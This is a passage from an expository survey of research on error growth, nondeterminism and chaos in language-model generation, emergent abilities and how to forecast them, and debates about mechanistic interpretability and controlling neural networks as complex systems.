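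Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in long tasks. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named some of the words each turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per turn fell over the run. It fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier turns. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

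Error can also increase with length for reasons other than small errors growing. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured how far GPT-2's probabilities for whole sentences were from the correct ones. The error grew faster with sentence length than it would have if each token had added the average error. But longer sentences are also rarer, and the model's probabilities were less accurate for rare sentences.

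The best evidence for an exponential law comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The research organisation METR measures an agent's task horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant hazard, where the chance of failure is the same in every minute of the task. On this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of 3.2-hour tasks and 99 per cent of tasks lasting about nine minutes. Ord cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

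Ord's model has the same mathematical form as LeCun's, but its hazard rate counts only failures from which the agent did not recover. That rate has fallen steeply with each generation of models, and the tasks they can complete have become correspondingly longer. LeCun may therefore have been roughly right about the shape of the curve, but the evidence has gone against his prediction that models which write token by token could not be made reliable over long outputs. If a model gets 10,000-token solutions right nine times in ten, LeCun's e for that model is about one in 95,000, and engineers reached such rates without the redesign he thought necessary. Very long tasks are still harder than short ones, as any constant risk of failure implies.

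### Eighty answers to one prompt

None of this requires two runs to start from slightly different states, but rounding provides a natural experiment in which they do. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

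In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model used over the internet can produce slightly different numbers for the same request. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same batch gives exactly the same result each time, so the cause is not parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

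The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

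Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, looked at the points where such runs diverge. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another run, on different hardware settings, gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. A tiny numerical difference can change the text only where the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

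Ordinary generation is quite unlike the logistic map, because choosing a token discards small differences in the probabilities, much as catching a pinball on a flipper removes the ball's accumulated error. Some rounding differences do survive, though, in the results that the program stores from earlier tokens. Two texts stay identical for a while and then differ by a whole word. In the Feynman texts, rounding slightly altered the probabilities during the first 102 tokens without changing the words. Eighty texts from one prompt are good evidence of sensitivity to rounding, but we can't calculate a Lyapunov exponent from them.

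### Chaos in a continuous loop

A small difference can persist if the program never picks a single token. Jones (2026) studied such a program in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. A model represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of 896 numbers in the smallest model he used. His program feeds back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. If "cat" has a probability of 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, the next input is 60 per cent of the embedding for "cat" plus 40 per cent of the embedding for "dog". The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the input never gets longer.

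One step of the loop multiplies a very small difference by

(1/T) Σ J

J describes how strongly the network's final internal state responds to a change in the input. Σ measures how widely the embeddings of the competing tokens are spread, weighted by their probabilities. At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that all differences shrink. At a low temperature, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so Σ falls towards zero faster than 1/T grows, and differences also shrink. At intermediate temperatures, several tokens compete, and a slight change in their probabilities can shift the blend a long way.

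Jones found chaos at these intermediate temperatures. The Lyapunov exponent was positive at some settings in all three model families he studied, whose models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. He also steered the models by adding a fixed list of numbers to their internal state, which made chaos more widespread. When he varied steering and temperature together in the smallest model, between 6 and 15 per cent of the settings were chaotic, depending on the prompt. At most of the other settings, the loop settled into repeating text such as "is it is it".

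In one part of this range the typical exponent was about 0.3 per step, so a small difference doubled roughly every 2.3 steps. Jones then ran each loop twice from the same start, changing only how the program grouped the loops into batches. The text differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. With the same grouping, the two runs were identical to the last digit. This is strong evidence of chaos, because he removed the noise, measured the growth rate and checked that rounding errors grew at about that rate. These runs used 64-bit arithmetic. In the less precise 16-bit format that language models usually use, nearly all the loops diverged within a step or two, whether or not they were chaotic.

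Some recent methods, such as Soft Thinking, do feed blends back into a model. Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system because it selects one token at each step and its text keeps growing. He also tested whether chaos in his loop is associated with worse ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its continuous loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once he accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

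Farid writes that nobody has measured the exponent for ordinary generation, and he lists it as an open problem. The usual definitions need adapting because the text a model reads gets longer at every step, so the process never returns to an earlier state. He also cites Jaca and colleagues (2026), who reported that when models write out their reasoning, their internal states depend sensitively on the starting point, stay within bounds and trace fractal patterns. Chaos would produce all three, but random token choices can also make two runs diverge. Chaos in ordinary generation remains a conjecture until somebody measures how fast very small differences grow with the randomness held fixed.

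### Repetition, incoherence and temperature

At low temperatures, small models usually fail by repeating themselves, which is almost the opposite of chaos. Farid gave GPT-2 and a small Pythia model 40 prompts each at temperature zero. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended up repeating the same phrase or passage.

Above zero the program can leave such a loop by picking a different token. If only one alternative is a serious competitor and its score is lower by a gap Δ, its chance at each attempt is roughly

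e^(−Δ/T)

when the temperature is low. This is also the form of the chemist's law for how often molecules get over an energy barrier. Farid found that the gap widens as the loop repeats, since every repetition adds to the text the same words that the model then reads. In GPT-2 the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, before levelling off. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula gives a chance of escape of about 1 in 100 in the sixth cycle and 1 in 1,400 in the twentieth.

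At a temperature of 0.3, 68 per cent of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop, while at 0.9 and above none did. But higher temperatures also produced incoherent text. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82 per cent at a temperature of 0.8, and was below 25 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9. Farid judged coherence by the amount of repetition and by the probability another model assigned to the text, and neither measures meaning.

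Nakaishi and colleagues (2024) argued that GPT-2's change from repetitive to incoherent text is a true phase transition. They labelled the words by part of speech and measured how the correlation between labels falls as the words get further apart. Near the transition it followed a power law, falling as a power of the distance, which is far slower than exponential decay. Correlations in natural language behave similarly. Physicists associate power laws with critical points, the thresholds at which some phase transitions occur, so models might produce useful text when they run close to one.

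A power law is weaker evidence of a critical point than it seems. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied an artificial language in which each text grows from a tree. One symbol at the top produces two below it, each of these produces two more, and the bottom row is the text. The language's exact probabilities are known, so the study used no trained network. Correlations followed a power law across a wide range of temperatures, with no sign of a critical point.

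The tree itself explains this. Two tokens that are r places apart typically share an ancestor about log₂ r levels up. If the correlation is multiplied by c for each level, it is

c^(log₂ r) = r^(log₂ c)

which is a power law for any c between 0 and 1. If c is one half, for example, the correlation is proportional to 1/r. Changing the temperature changes c, and with it the steepness of the curve, but the curve remains a power law.

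This does not refute Nakaishi and colleagues, who also reported that the statistics of the text settled unusually slowly near the transition. Kühn and Rosenow studied one kind of artificial grammar, and trained models may behave differently. The temperature at which a transition occurs is also uncertain, since Kühn and Rosenow mention work by Bahamondes that put one in GPT-2 at about 0.1. A user can find the range that gives coherent text by trying several temperatures, whether or not the edges of that range are true phase transitions.

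### Different words and different answers

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born, since Queens is part of the city. If we count distinct texts, these two answers are a divergence, although a reader would learn much the same from either.

Sometimes the answer changes too. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The test has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was 1 point, partly because chance differences cancel over more problems. With 32-bit numbers the AIME score did not vary. *Stochastic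 CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

Jones ran language models on 256 school mathematics problems, once in batches of 8 and once in batches of 16, and compared the answers. An ordinary model that wrote out its working at temperature zero changed 2.3 per cent of its final answers, and it got 89 per cent of the problems right. Three reasoning models, which picked tokens at random but used the same random numbers in both runs, changed between 10 and 22 per cent. All of these changes came on problems where at least one run hit its length limit, and no answers changed in the 477 cases where a model finished within the limit both times. When Jones gave one of the models a longer limit, it still changed 17 per cent of its answers to 128 problems, and he warns that the results do not show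 how often completed reasoning would change.

Software can make a model produce exactly the same text each time, but the model then runs more slowly. A test batch took 42 seconds instead of 26 with Thinking Machines Lab's improved software, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent. To measure how good a model is, Yuan and colleagues recommend picking tokens at random, running the test many times and reporting the average with its margin of error, for much the same reason that weather services run ensembles.

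## Sudden new abilities in larger models

A scaling law can forecast a language model's loss, but users care about whether the model can add, translate or write a working program. Some of these abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases, which it called emergent abilities, where smaller models did no better than chance at a task and larger ones did much better.

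Most of the cases used few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. On a test of short sums, such as adding two three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects including history and law, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

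Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion weights, which extrapolating from the GPT-3 scores would not have predicted. Current models do well on these old tests, but abilities that no model has yet may be just as hard to predict. If useful skills can appear without warning, dangerous ones might too, such as writing malicious software.

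### Anderson's argument

Wei and colleagues use a general definition of emergence in which "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They adapted it from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had drawn on "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the smallest parts is not enough to work out the rest of science, because large collections of parts follow regularities that need their own concepts. In a crystal, for example, the atoms sit at some points and not at others, even though the basic laws are the same at every point in space. Physicists call this a broken symmetry. The crystal is also rigid, which no single atom is, and an engineer describes it by its stiffness and density without mentioning atoms.

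This argument does not imply that the new property must appear suddenly or that it is impossible to forecast. Wei and colleagues added the idea of suddenness when they compared the jumps to phase transitions. Part of the unpredictability follows from their definition. If small models' scores show no trace of an ability, extrapolating those scores will not predict it, but some other measurement of the same models might.

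The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance but two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

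| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the third, the model gets rid of more than half its mistakes and earns almost nothing for it. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero, and a researcher would record it as lacking the ability. (This is LeCun's formula for long answers again, except that here the length stays fixed and the error rate changes.)

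Published results for three-digit addition fit this pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes them from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights got 1, 8 and 80 per cent of the sums right. For each doubling in size, the score rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two, which looks like a take-off. If each answer is treated as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. This accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later, so the take-off disappears. This is only a rough check, because real models don't get digits wrong independently.

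Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer that GPT-3 models gave to arithmetic problems. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. Over 92 per cent of these claimed jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tests vanished when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct option. They also produced a jump on purpose,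 using networks that classified handwritten characters. The networks improved gradually with size, but appeared to acquire the skill suddenly once a mark required several correct characters in a row.

If a jump has this cause, a forecaster can predict it by extrapolating the accuracy per token and raising it to the tenth power. The jump still matters to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run.

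### Jumps that the scoring does not explain

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They found that the probability small models gave to correct answers rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. But scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right. The Brier score results resolve that objection for LaMDA, but not for every model. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still found a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves claimed only that some of the published emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models cannot have them.

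Smoother metrics are also difficult to use in forecasting, because a forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand and may not know which one will matter. It is easy to find one that rises gradually after a large model has shown where the ability appears.

Some jumps happen within a single training run. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, can memorise all their training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they start getting nearly all the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), Rubin and colleagues calculated that grokking in a two-layer network is a phase transition of the same kind as boiling, where one state abruptly replaces another. Other researchers found that the network's internal structure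 changes gradually while its score on new examples is still flat, so someone who examined that structure might be able to predict the jump.

Hong and Hong looked for a similar transition in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained to generate Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They tracked the length and variety of the words it produced and how many were real words. These measures all changed abruptly at the same time early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong argue that they avoided the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, but a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, as in the ten-token example on a smaller scale. Average word length is less open to this objection. But all the measures describe the same text from one small model, so their agreement is weak evidence of a phase transition.

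### The luck of the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Larger networks were more likely to end up in the successful group, and this probability rose gradually over most of the range of sizes.

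Researchers who study the effect of size usually train one model at each size, so they see only one of the results that chance could have produced at that size. Suppose the probability of acquiring an ability rises steadily with size, from 20 per cent for a small model to 50 per cent for a medium one and 80 per cent for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each still has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which is equally likely to come at the medium size or the large one. There is also an 8 per cent chance that the small and large models succeed while the medium one fails, which would look as though the ability had disappeared and come back.

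Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Networks with one layer perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but they never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide the networks were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers. But most runs succeeded only in much larger networks, so a chart with one run per size would usually put the threshold in the wrong place.

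The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the split was not an artefact of the scoring.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with an existing Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news articles and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most copies scored close to zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, because they had not learned to reply with one of the options. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored close to zero while others scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent,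 all 80 copies scored about 25 per cent or better. A model three times as large already did so with the 10 per cent mixture. The sudden change in this experiment came largely from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

The copies' general training loss clustered around a single value, with no such split. This explains how the loss can follow a smooth scaling law while particular skills change abruptly.

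In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples did not show whether to move the main auxiliary verb or the first one, which differ in a sentence such as "My unicorn that can sing does move". Most six-layer networks correctly learned to move the main one and scored 100 per cent on such sentences, but some learned to move the first one and scored zero. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, because they applied neither rule consistently.

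All this evidence comes from small networks or from larger ones that the researchers had partly erased. Nobody knows how often a frontier model lacks an ability that it would have gained with a different random seed. The ten Pythia models of each size in the PolyPythias experiment had similar average scores, which suggests that the effects of the seed largely cancel out over a broad test.

### Emergence as a simpler description

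David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, think that AI researchers have misread Anderson. In their view, the "different" in Anderson's title refers to new variables, such as the pressure of a gas, that let scientists predict a system's behaviour while ignoring its small parts.

So their minimum requirement for emergence is a simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. A surprising or abrupt change is not enough. For example, a half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

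They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state has a new description.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them to work better.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks with which it can encode regularities.
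- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

Emergence is harder to establish in systems that learn than in crystals. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed it to. Training adjusts every weight of a language model to fit text full of human knowledge, so a new ability may have come from the text. Krakauer and colleagues call quartz a "knowledge-out" case and language models a "knowledge-in" case. Emergence is possible in both, but they argue that test scores alone cannot establish it in a language model. Researchers have to find the simpler description inside the network.

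They examined claims about sudden improvements, about abilities that nobody had specifically trained, and about internal models of the world, and judged the evidence incomplete for all three. They consider the last the most promising. One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and appeared to keep track of the board internally. Krakauer and colleagues point out that another study found a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact model, and they consider the evidence that the network relied on its internal board weak. They were more impressed by a convolutional network in which the statistics of the weights changed form as performance improved. (They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they think nobody has shown in a language model.)

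This is a stricter test than McKenzie's, under which any ability that the individual artificial neurons lack would count as emergent. Wei and colleagues treat emergence as making a model harder to predict, whereas Krakauer and colleagues think it makes a system easier to predict, because a few variables replace a great many. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about language models, forecasters are missing a useful shortcut, though one may still exist.

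### Why a threshold is not chaos

A sudden new ability is a threshold effect rather than chaos, though it can look like the butterfly effect because a slightly larger model does something that a slightly smaller one cannot. In chaos, small differences grow over time within one system. With a threshold, the outcome depends on a fixed quantity, such as a model's size, and small differences in that quantity matter only close to the threshold. For example, water at 10.0 °C and water at 10.1 °C are both too warm to freeze.

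The logistic map has thresholds of this kind. At r = 2.9 it settles on one value, and at r = 3.1 it alternates between two. The change happens at exactly r = 3, and the map is not chaotic just below or just above that point.

Better information also helps far more with a threshold than with chaos. Suppose an ability appears at 50 billion weights, but a forecaster knows this only to within 20 billion. The forecast is uncertain for models with 30 to 70 billion weights. An estimate ten times as precise narrows that range to between 48 and 52 billion, and forecasts for all other sizes are reliable.

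The effect of the random seed is not evidence of chaos either. Kwok and colleagues' experiments showed that training is very sensitive to small changes at the start, so a tiny difference might well decide which group a network joins. But a slight push can also decide which way a ball rolls from a ridge between two valleys, without any chaos. Zhao and colleagues compared finished networks and did not measure how fast differences grew.

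Thresholds are hard to forecast because there is too little data. If every existing model scores at chance, forecasters can't use the scores to predict where the rise will begin, so they need another measurement that changes earlier.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A model's loss is the obvious candidate for predicting its abilities. Several research groups have found that two models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if one is larger and the other trained for longer. Lourie and colleagues report that this also holds across different network designs, as long as the models learned from the same data. A forecaster can then use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, and estimate its score from a curve that relates scores to loss.

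The curve relating loss to task scores is the weakest step in such a forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve on only 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Models with the same loss perform alike, but a forecaster cannot infer from this how a model would perform at a loss that none has reached.

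The results also depended on details of the method. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text, the training data that had seemed better for one task seemed worse. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and showed three whose trends looked different. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

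The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks whose scores fitted a simple curve in one set of models, not a success rate for forecasts. A wider range of models might have revealed a trend in some of the other tasks. Still, the figure is a reason to check each task before trusting the method.

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every available model is still at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning examples move the threshold further. They described scores by

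score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

E = k (log D)^α + C

with k, α and C as adjustable constants. To forecast the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

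They fitted the formula to versions of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in its training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and a test of school mathematics, they could forecast the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the compute used for the first model that had it. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, they needed about half. Forecasts from weaker models failed, sometimes by a wide margin.

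A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly generous. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight model, which they estimated would require about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. The difference would be less for the smaller models in the main test, and some of those forecasts were off by much less than 0.1. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of the forecast size, so nobody can check the programming forecast directly.

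Researchers can forecast an ability much further ahead once models have begun to show it. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI used models with 1,000 times less compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on such tasks.

The third approach pools results from many developers' models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the correlations between benchmark scores to estimate a few underlying abilities, then related those abilities to compute within each family of models. Forecasters can therefore use models that others have already trained and tested. The method relies on the correlations holding in larger models, and they would not hold for a new skill that is unrelated to the old ones.

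None of these methods removes the variation caused by the random seed. For skills like those that Zhao and colleagues studied, forecasters could at most predict, before training, the probability that a model will acquire the skill and how well it will perform if it does. Estimating that probability takes many training runs at each model size, which is practical only for small models.

The evidence therefore supports scepticism about claims to know the exact size at which a particular ability will appear, especially when all existing models fail at it. The same scepticism applies to predictions that an ability will not appear. GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test at every size, but this was of very little use in predicting how the next model would do. The evidence gives no reason to doubt forecasts of the loss, or of a score that has already started to rise along a tested curve.

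## Whether complexity rules out understanding a model's inner workings

A test score shows how well a model answered the questions, but not how it arrived at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. Neel Nanda, who now leads such research at Google DeepMind, compared it on the podcast AXRP (2023) to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. That file contains the whole program, but in a form that people can hardly read.

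Anyone who has a copy of a model can read every weight and record every signal, but people lack a description of the model that is short enough to understand. Such a description might let them predict what the model would do in untested situations. Some writers argue from complex systems theory that the search for such descriptions will fail, or that large models will be hard to control even if it succeeds.

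### Starting from the parts

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, blames the field's disappointing results on a mistaken assumption about what kind of thing a neural network is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex systems have huge numbers of components with weak nonlinear connections, and they show emergent properties that a few components would not.
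2. Scientists rarely get far with such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.
3. Large AI models are complex systems.
4. Researchers should therefore start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity, and not from single neurons or circuits (groups of connected neurons that together perform some task).

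Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from unexplained interaction among a great many parts and do not appeal to chaos. Their weather example relies on the number of molecules, not on the growth of small errors that makes weather chaotic. They also note that models often behave much as before after researchers remove entire layers, which is some evidence against chaos.

The weather is also an awkward example for them, because physics-based weather models work from the parts upwards. These models divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate how the air in each cell affects its neighbours. Storms then appear in the simulation without anyone programming them in. This works because a cell of air, unlike a molecule, is a useful size of part. The second premise therefore supports looking for the right level of description, which may not be near the top.

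Kästner and Crook start from the same premise in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* but give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms, by dividing a capacity into simpler functions, finding the part that performs each one, and testing the result by interfering with that part. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that biologists do not begin with subatomic particles, but biologists did explain how muscles contract by finding two kinds of protein filament that slide past each other.

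Kästner and Crook also answer the objection that large models are too complex for anyone to understand their inner workings. Nobody could examine GPT-3's 175 billion weights one by one, but the same patterns recur in many places, and a fairly abstract description is often enough. Complexity is no reason to prefer one recommendation over the other if it can support both, so somebody has to find out at which level a model has regularities.

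The two camps' methods are more alike than their labels suggest. Interpretability researchers mostly look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept and often involve many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which also uses patterns across many neurons to detect, strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. The camps still disagree about whether it is worth tracing how one pattern gives rise to the next.

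Dividing a system into parts can work even when the parts interact nonlinearly, although the second premise often rests on the claim that it can't. Epidemiologists routinely divide a population into people who are susceptible, infected or immune. They make the number of new infections proportional to the product of the sizes of the first two groups, which is nonlinear, and repeat the calculation day by day. If an infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, the epidemic shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune. The mean-field theory of random networks also predicted averages by following them from layer to layer. Statistics and iteration can handle a lot of nonlinearity when the question is about aggregates.

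### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument that doesn't depend on complex systems theory. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind would take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image shows a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

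A complete explanation of a terabyte-sized model surely cannot fit in a kilobyte. A kilobyte can take 2^8,000 different forms and a terabyte 2^8,000,000,000,000, so almost no terabyte file can be compressed to a kilobyte without losing information. Trained models are not random files, but nobody has come close to compressing one that much.

A short explanation can answer one question about a model even if the whole model is too complex to describe briefly. Similarly, a single number can give the average of a terabyte of temperature readings, though no paragraph could reproduce them all. Kästner and Crook describe a case involving CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a paper label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains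 the mistake and predicts what will happen with untried labels.

The best-tested example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 weights, but a sentence or two can describe how it works. Early neurons detect simple edges and stripes, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. At four bytes per weight, the circuit takes up 200 kilobytes, over a thousand times as much as that description.

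Olah and colleagues tested whether the description was correct. They tested the neurons with artificial curves in different colours and fillings, to rule out that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the description. The handmade circuit responded to images in much the same way as the trained one.

Curve detection is an easy case because it is a small part of an old classifier, and the researchers could guess what to look for. Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a better objection, that a short explanation drops the edge cases, where accidents tend to happen. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to show. They can show that a model contains a certain mechanism just by finding it, but to show that it contains no dangerous mechanism, they have to account for everything else in the terabyte as well.

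The compression argument is therefore a strong objection to certifying a model as safe by understanding all of it, but a weak objection to looking for particular faults. It applies equally to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because a description of large-scale patterns is also a compression and leaves out exceptions.

### Whether networks resist control

Some AI safety researchers make a related argument about control. They begin with complex adaptive systems that people have struggled to manage. A city builds roads to relieve congestion, but the roads attract more drivers until traffic is worse than before. A park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, but the predator also eats native animals. In each case, the system's parts respond to the intervention and to one another, which causes unintended consequences.

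The next premise is that neural networks are complex systems. Networks have weights that adapt to the data and to each other, often learn several mechanisms for the same job, and gain new abilities as they grow. The conclusion is that ordinary engineering, with its separate modules and backup parts, will not be enough to make networks safe, and that developers should also avoid self-reinforcing feedback, train models to have limited aims, and leave some systems unbuilt.

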